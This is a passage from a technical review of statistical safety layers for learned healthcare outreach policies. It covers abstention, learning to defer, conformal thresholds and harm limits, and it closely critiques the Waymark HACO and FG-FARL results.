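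Outreach has the same problem wherever staff have never tried an action on a certain kind of member. If they start visiting one such member in a thousand, the first thousand records of these members will contain about one informative case. More records don't reduce hidden confounding either. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues observe in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) that only measuring the missing fact might reduce it.

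What abstaining can achieve depends on whether the risk comes from chance or from missing evidence. When the risk is pure chance, handing the case over helps only if the fallback has a better action available. When the records lack trials of an action, someone has to try it, perhaps through the kind of random choice described above for low-stakes messages. A layer that hands every such member to staff who always send a text will never collect the missing evidence, so it will keep abstaining on the same members for years.

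### Two patients with the same estimate

Suppose two patients each have an estimated harm of 2% if the policy acts. The plausible range is 1.5% to 2.5% for the first patient and 0.5% to 8% for the second. The team's limit is 4%.

A rule based on the mean lets the policy act for both patients, while a rule based on the upper bound lets it act for the first, whose bound is 2.5%, but makes it abstain for the second, whose bound is 8%.

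The better rule depends on what the fallback can find out. Suppose the second patient's range is wide because the record doesn't show whether the patient still takes insulin. The chance that they do is four in five, and their risk is then 0.5%. If they don't, their risk is 8%. The average risk is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2%. Suppose also that the fallback's action carries a 3% risk either way.

If the fallback is a fixed rule that applies its action without checking whether the patient takes insulin, the handover raises the risk from 2% to 3%, and the rule on the mean was right. A nurse who phones first can keep the policy's choice for a patient who takes insulin and change it for one who doesn't, which brings the expected harm to 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%. Handing over under the upper-bound rule then halves the harm, and the call is worthwhile if it adds less than one percentage point of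 risk. A call to the first patient would reveal nothing comparable.

A range can also be wide because the records contain few similar patients, and a phone call will not narrow it. There is still a case for caution, because the model could be wrong about all such patients in the same way. In a programme with 1,000 members like the second patient, 80 could then come to harm instead of the expected 20.

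A rule based on the mean prediction should at least average over the plausible versions of the model, because a single fitted equation can lead to a different decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more. The fitted equation gave 5.1%, but the average over the plausible versions of the model was 4.7%, which reverses the decision. The mean is also not enough when costs rise disproportionately as outcomes get worse. *Improving Image-Based Precision Medicine with Uncertainty-Aware Causal Models* (2023) used data from multiple sclerosis trials and found that decisions based on the whole predicted distribution of new brain lesions had a lower expected cost than decisions based on the average.

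A wide interval matters to an upper-bound rule only if it crosses the limit. According to *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, if the limit is 10%, a range of 30% to 95% may be acceptable because every value in it leads to the same decision, but a narrower range of 5% to 30% may not be. The rule also abstains more often for people whom the records represent poorly. Riley and colleagues cite a study of cancer patients in which predictions for Black patients were more uncertain than those for other groups. Whether extra abstention helps such patients depends on the quality of the fallback.

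Gutman and colleagues apply an interval to the difference between two treatments, which is closer to the corrected rule. Their system recommends a treatment only if the whole interval favours it, and defers if the interval includes zero. The team can widen the interval to allow for a chosen amount of hidden confounding. Estimates from old records suggested that the method would improve on current practice for patients with heart failure and kidney injury. One drawback is that the system defers whether the interval runs from −0.1 to +0.1 percentage points or from −10 to +10. In the first case either treatment would do, and a review would be wasted.

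### Learning to defer

The corrected rule needs to know where the human does better than the machine. Learning to defer estimates this from records of human decisions. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. Each training record contains the case x, the true answer y and the human's answer m. The method fits a classifier h and a gate r, where r(x) = 1 means defer, to minimise the average of

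(1 − r(x)) · [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · [m ≠ y],

in which each square bracket counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The best possible gate defers when the human's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the classifier's likeliest answer.

A count of mistakes is hard to minimise directly, so the usual method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each training case, it raises the score of the true answer and, if the human was right, the score of "defer" too. The trained system defers when "defer" scores highest. It can do this before any human looks at the case because it has learned which kinds of case people tend to get right. CoDoC, which divides medical images between an algorithm and clinicians, uses a similar idea.

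Suitable records are scarce. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, found one public dataset that suited their purpose, with 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI help. Because different radiologists had read different images, Sun and colleagues pooled them into one composite reader, which hides individual strengths. Standard learning to defer reached 92.0% accuracy, the same as the AI alone and slightly below radiologists with AI help (92.3%). Adding a third option, to defer and show the radiologist the AI's opinion, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred. The best gates, which choose among the three options, worked without the image, and one reached 97.5% using only the name of the disease. On this dataset, a short table of whom to trust for each disease might therefore have done as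 well.

The method also assumes that human accuracy stays as it was in the records. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy scans correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They propose giving the gate a record of the expert's recent correct and incorrect decisions, but tested this only on simulated experts.

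Deferral can change human accuracy. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that three methods that deferred about 10% of chest X-rays overall deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. The human reviewer therefore sees an unusual mix of cases. In an experiment with 226 people sorting pictures of galaxies, accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% when half the pictures were smooth and 62% when nine in ten were. After long runs of one answer, people were more likely to switch wrongly to the other. Galaxy sorting is very different from nursing, but the result is a good reason to measure reviewers' accuracy on the mix of cases they will actually receive.

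A more basic obstacle for outreach is that the record shows only the outcome of the action taken. If a member received a visit, nobody knows what would have followed a text, so there is no outcome against which to judge that alternative. An X-ray, by contrast, has one true answer against which both the radiologist and the machine can be scored.

### Policy Learning with Abstention

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses that obstacle for a choice between two actions. The authors use the importance weights from off-policy evaluation to estimate how well each candidate policy would have performed. Outcomes range from 0 to 1, and higher values are better.

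Abstaining scores the average outcome of the two actions, as a coin flip between them would on average, plus a fixed bonus p. If the actions differ in effect by τ, always choosing the better one scores |τ|/2 more than the coin flip. Abstaining therefore scores higher whenever |τ| is below 2p, even if the policy would always choose the better action. If the policy might choose wrongly, abstaining scores higher over a wider range of τ.

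The algorithm starts from a limited family of policies, such as all decision trees with three levels of questions, and proceeds in four steps:

1. It splits the records in half and finds the policy with the highest estimated value on the first half.
2. It keeps every policy whose estimated value is close enough to the best that the data can't clearly separate them. The allowed gap shrinks as records accumulate.
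3. It turns each surviving policy into an abstaining one, which acts where it agrees with the best policy and abstains where it disagrees.
4. On the second half of the records, it picks the abstaining policy with the highest value, bonus included.

For example, the best policy might phone members with two or more emergency visits in a month and text the rest, while a near-best policy phones members with one or more. The two policies disagree only about members with exactly one visit, so the abstaining version makes no decision for them.

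The main theorem bounds the shortfall, meaning the value of the best policy in the family minus the value of the abstaining one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most a constant times

(d·log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p·n·κ²),

where n is the number of records, d measures how complex the family is, and κ is a lower limit on the probability of either action in the records. The shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for ordinary policy learning. A hundred times as many records cut the ordinary bound by a factor of about 10 and this one by about 100.

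The other terms in the bound matter as much in practice. If past actions were assigned by a fair coin toss, κ is 0.5 and 1/κ² is 4. If staff chose home visits only 2% of the time, 1/κ² is 2,500, and the bound is 625 times as large. Halving the bonus doubles the bound. The theorem also counts the bonus as part of the value. If the fallback is no better than a coin toss, the bonus does not reflect a real gain, and the guarantee returns to the slower 1/√n rate.

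In terms of the corrected cost rule, p is the fallback's advantage over a coin toss, minus the cost of review. Sawarni and colleagues give p the same value for every case, which is also the weakness of c in the basic rule. They offer one principled way to choose it. If outcomes may have shifted by up to α since the records were made, and a random choice replaces each abstention, setting p = α/2 gives the policy with the best worst case. A team worried about a shift of two percentage points would use a bonus of one percentage point.

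Their procedure for improving safely on a baseline removes much of the guesswork by replacing the bonus with an actual fallback. The team learns a policy with a small bonus for abstaining and fills every abstention with the baseline, such as usual care. It then uses separate records to estimate how much better the combination is than the baseline alone, and subtracts a margin for statistical error that accounts for the number of attempts. If the result is above zero, the team adopts the combination. If not, it tries a larger bonus, which usually means more abstention and fewer departures from the baseline. If no attempt succeeds, the team keeps the baseline. Abstaining on doubtful cases also makes the comparison less noisy, because the combination and the baseline don't differ where they choose the same action.

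In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the procedure kept the rate of wrong adoptions at or below the intended 5%. It found improvements more often than the alternatives did when there were 1,000 records or more, but testing the single best policy worked better with 500 or fewer.

All of these tests used synthetic data with known action probabilities. The method chooses between two actions at a single moment, whereas the Waymark records contain nine actions in long sequences. Sawarni and colleagues also leave open how to run the algorithm efficiently on decision trees. The theory assumes no hidden confounding. If there is any, the estimate for the new policy could be wrong by more than the margin, and a policy worse than usual care could pass the test.

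## Setting one risk threshold for everyone

The simplest safety layer compares each case's predicted risk with a single limit, called a global threshold, and sends cases above it to the fallback. Conformal calibration sets that limit using the ranked scores of held-out cases, which are past cases the risk model was not trained on. In its basic form, the method provides a mathematical guarantee that limits how many cases the layer blocks, but does not limit harm.

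### The procedure on ten cases

Basu and colleagues split the Waymark records by date, with 70% for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. They fitted the risk model to the training records and used it to score the calibration cases. The method then ranks those scores from lowest to highest, takes one as the threshold, and blocks new cases that score higher.

The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of held-out cases and α is the share of cases the team is willing to block. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) sets out this rule.

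Suppose the model gives ten held-out cases predicted risks of 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.7%, 0.9%, 1.1%, 1.4%, 1.8%, 2.5%, 3.9% and 7.2%. With α = 0.2, the threshold's position in this list is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so the threshold is 3.9%. The layer then blocks the member with diabetes, whose predicted risk is 6%. With α = 0.1, the position rounds up to 10, the threshold is 7.2%, and the same member passes. With α = 0.05, the position rounds up to 11, but the list has only ten scores, so the layer has to let every case through to keep its guarantee.

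If a new case resembles the ten old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the combined ranking. The score is no higher than the 3.9% threshold in nine of those places, so the layer keeps the case with probability 9/11, or 82%. In general, the same counting guarantees a probability of at least 1 − α.

The calculation never used the outcomes of the ten cases. A model that assigned risks by lottery would come with the same guarantee.

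The 82% is also an average over many possible sets of ten cases, but a clinic usually calibrates only once. In this example there is a 15% chance that the threshold will keep fewer than 70% of future cases. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with images of colon tissue. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right tissue type 90% of the time, but with ten calibration images, 19% of the calibration sets gave a figure below 85%. With 200 images, such shortfalls disappeared. Waymark had roughly 416,000 decisions for calibration, so they are not a concern there.

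### When new cases differ from old ones

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new cases with the held-out ones would not change any probabilities. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, tested what happens without it. Five models learned to detect kidney disease from the records of a hospital in India, and Eniolade calibrated their prediction sets to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The sets contained the right answer for 80% to 98% of held-out patients from the same dataset, but for only 21% to 25% of 97 patients from a Boston hospital.

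The test was harsh as well as small, because the disease was much rarer among the Boston patients and seven of the 24 inputs were missing. Eniolade filled these in with typical values from India. Even so, one of the models, a logistic regression, gave a single definite answer for every Boston patient. A layer that abstained only when both answers remained possible would therefore never have abstained, even though the model was right for only 24% of these patients.

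Outreach records pose another problem because they contain about 16 decisions per member. Decisions about the same member tend to be similar, and a plain ranking gives the most weight to members with the most contacts. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives each member the same total weight. A decision about a member with 40 decisions then counts a tenth as much as one about a member with four.

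The original method covers only the first prediction about a new person. Mallick and colleagues extend it to people with a few earlier records, but they assume that the number of records carries no information about the person. This assumption is doubtful in outreach, where sicker members probably get more calls. Basu and colleagues rank decisions without such weights.

### What the Waymark threshold did

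Basu and colleagues call their system HACO, short for hybrid adaptive conformal offline reinforcement learning. They obtained the 3.77% limit by setting α at 0.10, which should keep about 90% of decisions. The layer kept 87.9%. The small gap could come from changes over time or from ties, because a model with two basic inputs gives many decisions the same score, and HACO blocks those that score exactly at the limit.

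So α determined the share of decisions the layer kept, and the harm rate among those decisions depended on how well the risk model ranked decisions by risk. The blocked 12.1% of decisions had a harm rate of about 6.7%, so they accounted for 0.81 of the overall 1.82 percentage points of harm, or 44%.

The threshold therefore misses 56% of the harm, and about 14 of every 15 cases it blocks did not end in harm. It still sorts cases usefully, since a random 12.1% of decisions would contain only 12.1% of the harm. But Basu and colleagues specify no fallback and do not estimate how blocked cases would fare under one, so they do not test whether blocking cases would prevent any harm.

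The reported harm rates, 1.82% overall and 1.15% among kept decisions, also cover the full dataset, including the periods used for training and calibration. A model this simple probably did not overfit, but separate results for the last 15% of records would have shown whether the threshold still worked on later cases.

High risk scores may mostly reflect how far a member's sequence of decisions has run, which is a weak basis for judging someone's risk. The other of the score's two basic inputs is the previous reward. If that reward is zero except after harm, as in Basu and colleagues' companion paper, a recent bad outcome can explain a high score in fewer than 2 of every 100 decisions. The layer blocks 12 of every 100, so most blocked decisions must owe their high scores mainly to their position in the sequence.

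HACO is described as masking unsafe actions, but the score is the same for all nine actions, so the layer permits either all of them or none. HACO then learns which action to prefer using only the kept decisions. It therefore cannot recommend any action for the members at highest risk, even if one of the nine would help them.

There is also little sign that the system learned much about choosing actions. For comparison, Basu and colleagues trained a model to imitate staff. It predicted the recorded action with an accuracy of 0.111, the same as random guessing among nine actions. Always naming the most common action would do at least as well. Either the recorded facts contain almost no information about why staff chose as they did, or something went wrong in the data or the model. HACO's own action model is of the same type as the imitation model, and Basu and colleagues report that the two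 have similar estimated values.

### The subgroup results

Basu and colleagues also compare groups of members by their average total reward, where a more negative number means more recorded harm.

| Group | Number counted | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 154,451 | −0.188 |
| 35–49 | 60,011 | −0.190 |
| 50–64 | 43,385 | −0.189 |
| 65 and over | 8,612 | −0.196 |
| Female | 95,832 | −0.184 |
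| Male | 72,294 | −0.195 |
| Black | 51,925 | −0.150 |
| White | 91,546 | −0.177 |
| Asian | 12,843 | −0.199 |
| Hispanic | 17,046 | −0.206 |
| Other | 93,105 | −0.218 |

The differences by sex and race, but not those by age, are larger than chance would explain. The two sexes add up to the 168,126 people in the dataset, but the age groups and the racial groups each add up to about 266,460, a discrepancy that needs an explanation. The analysis also counts people of unknown sex as male.

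These results describe what happened under past staff decisions, so even with correct counts they would not show whether the threshold treats groups fairly. A team would need to know what share of each group's decisions the layer blocks and how much harm remains among the decisions it allows. Basu and colleagues plot predicted against observed harm for each group, which is a relevant check because a shared limit is fair only if a predicted risk of 3.77% corresponds to the same actual rate of harm in every group.

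A single threshold can meet its overall target while failing badly on rare cases. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested conformal prediction on 15 datasets in which one answer was much rarer than the other. With one threshold, the prediction sets met the overall target, but at worst they contained the right answer for under 1% of rare cases. Using a separate threshold for each answer raised the share of rare cases whose sets contained the right answer by an average of 61.7 percentage points. The companion Waymark paper goes further and sets a local threshold from the records of similar members.

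### Putting a limit on harm

Conformal risk control, as described by Angelopoulos and colleagues, uses the outcomes to choose a setting that keeps the expected loss at or below α. For a safety layer, the loss can be 1 when the layer keeps a case that ends in harm, and 0 otherwise. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives a simple rule for a new case. The layer counts the held-out cases that ended in harm and scored no higher than the new one, adds 1, and divides by n + 1, where n is the number of held-out cases. It keeps the new case if the result is at most α.

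In the ten-case example, suppose the cases with scores of 1.4% and 2.5% ended in harm, and α is 0.2. A new case with a score of 2% has one harmful case below it, which gives 2/11, or 18%, so the layer keeps it. A new case with a score of 3% has two below it, which gives 3/11, or 27%, so the layer blocks it. If none of the ten cases had ended in harm, the layer would keep every new case.

Here α is the maximum acceptable share of all cases that the layer keeps and that end in harm. On the Waymark records, α = 0.10 would block nothing under this rule, because only 1.82% of all decisions ended in harm. HACO's threshold corresponds to an α of about 0.01, because HACO kept 87.9% of decisions and 1.15% of those ended in harm, which is about 1% of all decisions.

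Bai and Jin's rule holds for any risk score, but a poor score makes the layer block more cases than necessary. They show that if acting is worth more in some cases than in others, the best approach, with enough data, is to rank cases by expected harm divided by expected benefit.

The rule suits a team with a fixed limit on total harm, such as 10 harmful outcomes per 1,000 decisions. But a layer could stay within that limit by keeping only 100 of the 1,000 cases, even if 10 of those 100 end in harm. A team that wants every kept case to be low-risk should limit the harm rate among kept cases. Bai and Jin provide a second, more complicated procedure for this.

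That rate is harder to control because it can rise and fall as the threshold changes. In the example, it is 14% if the layer keeps the seven lowest scores, 25% if it keeps eight and 20% if it keeps all ten. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their basic guarantee can fail badly for a loss that can both rise and fall. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) restores a guarantee for procedures whose result barely changes when one case is left out. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) search from the most cautious setting towards the boldest and stop at the first failure. With a limit of 20%, and ignoring the small-sample correction, that search would keep seven cases, while a search from the boldest setting would keep all ten.

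A guarantee about the average may also be too weak for a team that calibrates only once. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use a confidence limit instead. For example, if 300 kept cases include no failures, the true failure rate is below 0.76% with 90% confidence. If no threshold passes the test, the system routes nothing to the model under test. Their procedure tries the loosest threshold first and moves to tighter ones until one passes, and they argue that this needs no correction for repeated attempts. This is mistaken because the testing principle they cite requires stopping at the first threshold that fails. Starting with a cautious threshold and loosening it would fix the problem.

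Their definition of failure is more useful to a care team. A case fails only if the chosen model does worse than the alternative by more than a set tolerance. This is close to the corrected cost rule in the previous section. To apply it, a team needs the outcomes of both options for every held-out case, but outreach records contain the outcome of only one.

### How many bad outcomes a test needs

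Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, test how often a severe case gets a harmful action, such as a melanoma sent to routine follow-up. If a system makes no errors on n severe cases, the upper limit on its true error rate is 1 − η^(1/n), where η is the accepted chance of a false assurance. For a single test with η = 0.05, ruling out an error rate above 5% takes 59 severe cases with no errors, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299.

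Li and Yu tested many candidate policies and several patient groups at once, so each test had to be stricter. Even with no errors, they needed 180 to 242 severe cases for the 5% limit and 918 to 1,233 for the 1% limit. Their three sets of medical images contained between 65 and 366 such cases, so none could support a claim at 1%. At 5%, the method certified the overall result for skin images but not the result for one rare cancer, because 42 cases without an error could not rule out an error rate as high as 21.6%.

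The Waymark records include about 50,000 decisions that ended in harm, which is enough, but a single clinic could easily have too few. Li and Yu found that their system referred every case when they added a referral option, counted it as harmless and gave it a very low penalty. A layer that ignores harm caused by the fallback can pass a safety test by sending every case to it.

### Harm under the new policy

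Conformal risk control applied to the Waymark records would still limit only the harm that followed the actions staff took. That limit no longer applies if the learned policy sends a text where staff would have visited.

Prinster and colleagues address this by limiting how far a new policy can move from one already known to be safe. They cap the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose that under the safe policy staff visit 2% of members like the one with diabetes and text the rest, while under the new policy they would visit half and text half. With β = 5, the cap on visits is 10%, which becomes about 17% after rescaling. The method raises β in steps, using importance weights to estimate the harm at each step and adding an allowance for the unseen case. It stops before the estimate exceeds α.

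This method requires a recorded outcome for each decision, the probability with which the old policy chose each action, and an old policy whose harm rate is already within the limit. If usual care has a harm rate of 1.82%, the method cannot guarantee 1.5%. Basu and colleagues describe the policy behind the Waymark records as unknown, and an imitation model that performs no better than chance is a poor way to reconstruct it. A programme that plans to use the method should log action probabilities from the start, which is easy wherever it already chooses low-stakes messages at random.

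The guarantee is an average over the population. It can't show that a particular action is safe for a particular member.

### Choosing α at launch

Basu and colleagues sensibly advise starting with a conservative setting and relaxing it as monitoring shows that the system is stable. However, they describe a smaller α as stricter, when under their own formula it is looser. At least 1 − α of the scores fall at or below the threshold, so α = 0.05 keeps about 95% of decisions and α = 0.20 keeps about 80%. A team that lowered α to be careful would block fewer decisions. A team can avoid this mistake by recording its launch setting as a risk limit and an expected number of blocked cases per week.

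The corrected cost rule can supply the risk limit. Suppose the fallback prevents a fraction ρ of the harm, and a review costs as much as c percentage points of admission risk. A review is worthwhile when ρ times the risk is at least c, so the limit should be c/ρ. With c at half a percentage point, as in the earlier example, the limit is 2.5% if the fallback prevents a fifth of the harm and 5% if it prevents a tenth. HACO's limit of 3.77% would suit a fallback that prevents about 13%. The share of held-out cases above the chosen limit then gives α. The calculation works only if predicted risks match observed ones, and it needs a value for ρ, which nobody knows at launch.

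Li and Yu suggest running the system silently first, so that it records its recommendations while staff work as usual. This shows how many cases the layer would block each week and from which groups, but measuring ρ requires a study of outcomes in live use.

### When to relax it

Suppose a team launches with a limit of 2.5% and later considers raising it to 3.77%. The change would affect only members whose risk falls between the two limits, moving their decisions from the fallback to the learned policy. A good record on cases below 2.5% is weak evidence about these members, because their risk is higher.

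Where either choice is acceptable for decisions between the two limits, the team could let the policy handle a random half of them and compare the results. To distinguish a 4% harm rate from a 3% one with 80% power, each half would need about 5,300 decisions, and more if many concern the same members. A programme the size of Waymark could collect that many. A programme with 2,000 members might make 33,000 decisions in a comparable period, with perhaps 5% of them between the two limits, so it would need years to collect enough. The team should also retrain a policy like HACO's before relaxing the limit, because it has learned only from decisions below the old limit.

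A team also needs to notice when the threshold has stopped working. The share of cases blocked can give an early warning, because calibration sets the expected share and staff can measure the actual one without waiting for outcomes. If a layer designed to block 12% of cases starts blocking 18%, the new cases probably no longer resemble the held-out ones.

Prinster and colleagues note that such a shift may call for recalibration, but with a threshold like HACO's, recalibration can hide a rise in risk. If a bad winter doubles every member's predicted risk, recalibrating with the same α doubles the limit to about 7.5%. The layer then passes 88% of decisions again, at twice the predicted risk. Until the team knows why risk has risen, it should keep the old limit and accept the extra reviews.

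## Setting thresholds for similar patients and groups

A single limit can be too loose for one person and too strict for another. Suppose a healthy 25-year-old's predicted risk rises from its usual 0.3% to 3.5% this week. The risk has risen more than tenfold but stays below the 3.77% limit in the first Waymark paper, so the layer allows the decision. Suppose also that a member with heart failure has a predicted risk of 5% even in a good week. The layer then blocks every decision for that member. A local threshold, set from the records of similar people, should catch the first case and distinguish good weeks from bad ones in the second.

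Predictions can also be less reliable for some people than for others. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, checked forecasts of brain changes and memory scores in Alzheimer's disease. They put a range around each forecast, using one setting for all patients, so that 90% of visits should fall within it. In one test, only 82.5% of visits by the most severely affected patients fell within the range. The single setting fell short in 44% of their checks on high-risk groups. Their headline figure of 57 failures in 68 checks is higher, apparently because it also counts failures of a second method that calibrates each group separately.

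A limit on harm can fail in the same way, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out for language models that abstain. Suppose 90% of kept cases come from a group with a harm rate of 1%, and the rest from a group with a rate of 9%. The overall rate is 1.8%, so a team that checks only this rate against a 2% limit would miss the higher rate in the second group.

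### Thresholds from the nearest past cases

The companion Waymark paper combines local thresholds with a scoring rule. As Basu and colleagues describe it, the system takes five steps for each new decision:

1. It describes the member by up to 64 facts from the record, plus the position in the sequence of decisions and the previous reward. It measures each of these in standard deviations from the average, so that none dominates because of its units.
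2. It finds the K closest past decisions among the calibration records. In the main result, K is 200.
3. For each of the nine actions, it predicts the risk of harm for all 200 neighbours and takes a high quantile of those predictions as the local threshold. With α = 0.1, about 20 neighbours score above it.
4. It blocks any action whose predicted harm for the member is at or above that action's local threshold.
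5. It scores the remaining actions and picks the best.

The score of action a in state s is

mean Q(s,a) − β · sd Q(s,a) − λ · p(s,a) − λ_cost · c(a).

Q is the predicted total reward, and a small ensemble of models supplies its mean and standard deviation. The other two terms are the predicted harm p and the cost c of staff time and travel. Managers can change the multipliers without retraining any models.

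If β = 0.5, λ = 1, and a text and a home visit both have a predicted harm of 3%, a text with a mean Q of −0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.02 scores −0.20 before staff costs. A visit with a mean of −0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.06 scores −0.18, so it ranks higher. But if the visit costs 16 units and the text 1, any λ_cost above about 0.0013 reverses the choice. The published results show the same sensitivity. In the appendix, the average cost falls from 16.0 units to 1.2 when λ_cost rises from 0 to 0.25, the first nonzero value that Basu and colleagues tried. A team that wants a mixture of visits and texts would need to test much smaller values.

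The paper's plain-language overview describes the local threshold as reflecting how often similar members came to harm after each action. The procedure in the appendix uses predicted risks instead, so if the model underestimates risk across a whole neighbourhood, the outcomes there will not correct the error. Using outcomes would require larger neighbourhoods, because 200 decisions at the average harm rate include about four harms, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

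The risk model also gives extra weight to the rare harmful cases during training, which inflates its predictions. If the weights fully balance harmful and harmless cases, a member with a true risk of 1.82% gets a predicted risk of about 50%. This doesn't change how members rank, so thresholds that depend only on rank still work. But a team that wants to state a limit as an actual risk percentage has to recalibrate the predictions first.

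With the paper's default risk model, the layer cannot block a visit and allow a text for the same member, even though each action has its own threshold. The model is a logistic regression in which the member's facts and the action are separate inputs, so switching from a text to a visit shifts everyone's log-odds of harm by the same amount. The member therefore ranks the same among the neighbours for every action, and the local rule blocks all nine actions or none. A model that lets the effect of an action depend on the member, such as Basu and colleagues' tree-based alternative, would avoid this.

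### When the local limit is the looser one

Suppose an action has a predicted harm of 5% for each of two members. The global threshold is 3.8%, while the local threshold is 2% in the healthier member's neighbourhood and 12% in the sicker member's.

| Rule | Healthier member | Sicker member |
|---|---|---|
| Global threshold only | Limit 3.8%, blocks | Limit 3.8%, blocks |
| Local threshold only | Limit 2%, blocks | Limit 12%, allows |
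| Lower of the two | Limit 2%, blocks | Limit 3.8%, blocks |

The purely local rule allows the action only for the person already in more danger. Using the lower of the local and global thresholds prevents this and still catches unusual risk in healthy people. An action with a predicted harm of 3% would pass the global threshold for both people, but the healthier person's local threshold would stop it.

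The paper's main text presents local thresholds as an extra restriction on top of the global one. But the method in the appendix blocks actions using the local threshold alone, and the appendix's theoretical notes give no rule for combining the two. The global threshold only selects the records from which the system learns which actions to prefer. So the method as published would allow the 5% action for the sicker member.

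There is a case for giving sicker members a higher threshold. If the risk comes from the illness, a sicker member may face a 5% risk whatever anyone does, and a handover would use up a review without reducing it. But the local quantile doesn't test whether the risk is unavoidable, because it compares the member with similar members and not the action with its alternatives. If a programme has served a whole group of similar members badly, their predicted risks will be high, and so will the threshold.

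The lower limit is the safer default, but it can cause more abstentions. If each threshold alone blocks 10% of cases, using both blocks between 10% and 20%. The team also loses the guarantee on the share of cases kept, though that guarantee did not limit harm.

### An estimated value of zero

Basu and colleagues estimate the policy's value at zero, compared with −0.165 for imitating staff. They interpret this as a prediction that the policy avoids all the harm that the reward counts. If so, managers would only have to decide how much staff time to use. The policy's expected effort at a member's first decision is 0.05 cost units, compared with 3.9 for a global threshold and 17.1 for imitation.

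That reading is hard to accept given the other policies' scores. Always choosing the cheapest action scores −0.173, the global threshold −0.169, the scoring rule without local thresholds −0.166, and a standard offline learning method −0.149. By this estimator, the choice of actions hardly matters. Yet adding local thresholds, which can only remove some of the same nine actions, apparently eliminates harm. Local thresholds without the scoring rule also score zero, so the blocking step must be responsible for that result.

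Blocking every action could produce an estimated value of zero even if it prevented no harm. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) describes an algorithm that starts with all values at zero, then repeatedly adds the recorded reward to the predicted value of the next state, weighting each action by the policy's probability of choosing it. The final estimate averages the weighted values over the first states in the records. If the layer has blocked all nine actions and the program gives each a probability of zero, the weighted value is zero. The estimate then doesn't distinguish between a case in which the system did nothing and one in which nothing went wrong.

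The effort figure supports the same conclusion. In the appendix, average cost settles at 1.0 when the cost penalty is high, so the minimum cost of an action is about 1 unit. If the main result uses the same units, an average of 0.05 means the system acted on at most about 5% of first decisions.

Ties in predicted risk could explain why the rule would block so many. At the first decision, every member has the same position in the sequence and no previous reward. If few other recorded facts differ, a member's 200 neighbours are nearly identical and have the same predicted risk, so the local threshold equals the member's own risk. Because the rule blocks anything at or above the threshold, it would block everything.

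The estimates for imitation also change with the evaluation settings, from −0.165 in the main comparison to between −0.068 and −0.090 in a series of lighter runs. Some change is expected because the lighter runs used 6 to 8 rounds of fitting instead of 15, and the number of rounds determines how many decisions ahead the estimate looks (*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The full system's value stayed at exactly zero in every setting listed, as one would expect from a policy that does nothing rather than one that prevents most harm.

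It is much more likely that the program blocked everything than that it ended unplanned admissions, although this isn't proven. The team could settle this by counting the decisions with no permitted action and assigning them the fallback's harm rate. If nearly all decisions went to usual care, the estimated harm rate would return to roughly that of usual care. Until someone does that count, the zero is not evidence that local thresholds reduce harm.

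### Thresholds for each group

A team can set one threshold for each of a few groups instead of finding neighbours for each member. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called FG-FARL, which has two modes. The coverage mode sets each group's threshold so that the layer keeps the same share of decisions in every group. The harm mode sets a cap equal to the harm rate among the decisions that a global threshold keeps, plus a tolerance ε. It then gives each group the loosest threshold that keeps the group's harm rate within that cap.

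With α = 0.10 and ε set at two percentage points, the results were as follows.

| Mode | Groups compared | Share of decisions kept | Harm rate among kept decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Age | 87.7–88.0% | 1.1–1.2% |
| Coverage | Race | 87.5–88.1% | 1.1–1.2% |
| Coverage | Sex | 87.8% | 1.1–1.2% |
| Harm | Race | 99.6–99.7% | 1.6–1.8% |
| Harm | Sex | 99.6–99.7% | 1.7% |

The harm mode effectively switched off the safety layer. The global threshold gave a harm rate of about 1.1%, and adding the tolerance put the cap at about 3.1%, well above every group's harm rate before any blocking. Changing α from 0.05 to 0.20 made no difference for the same reason. A tolerance below half a percentage point would have made the cap low enough to have some effect.

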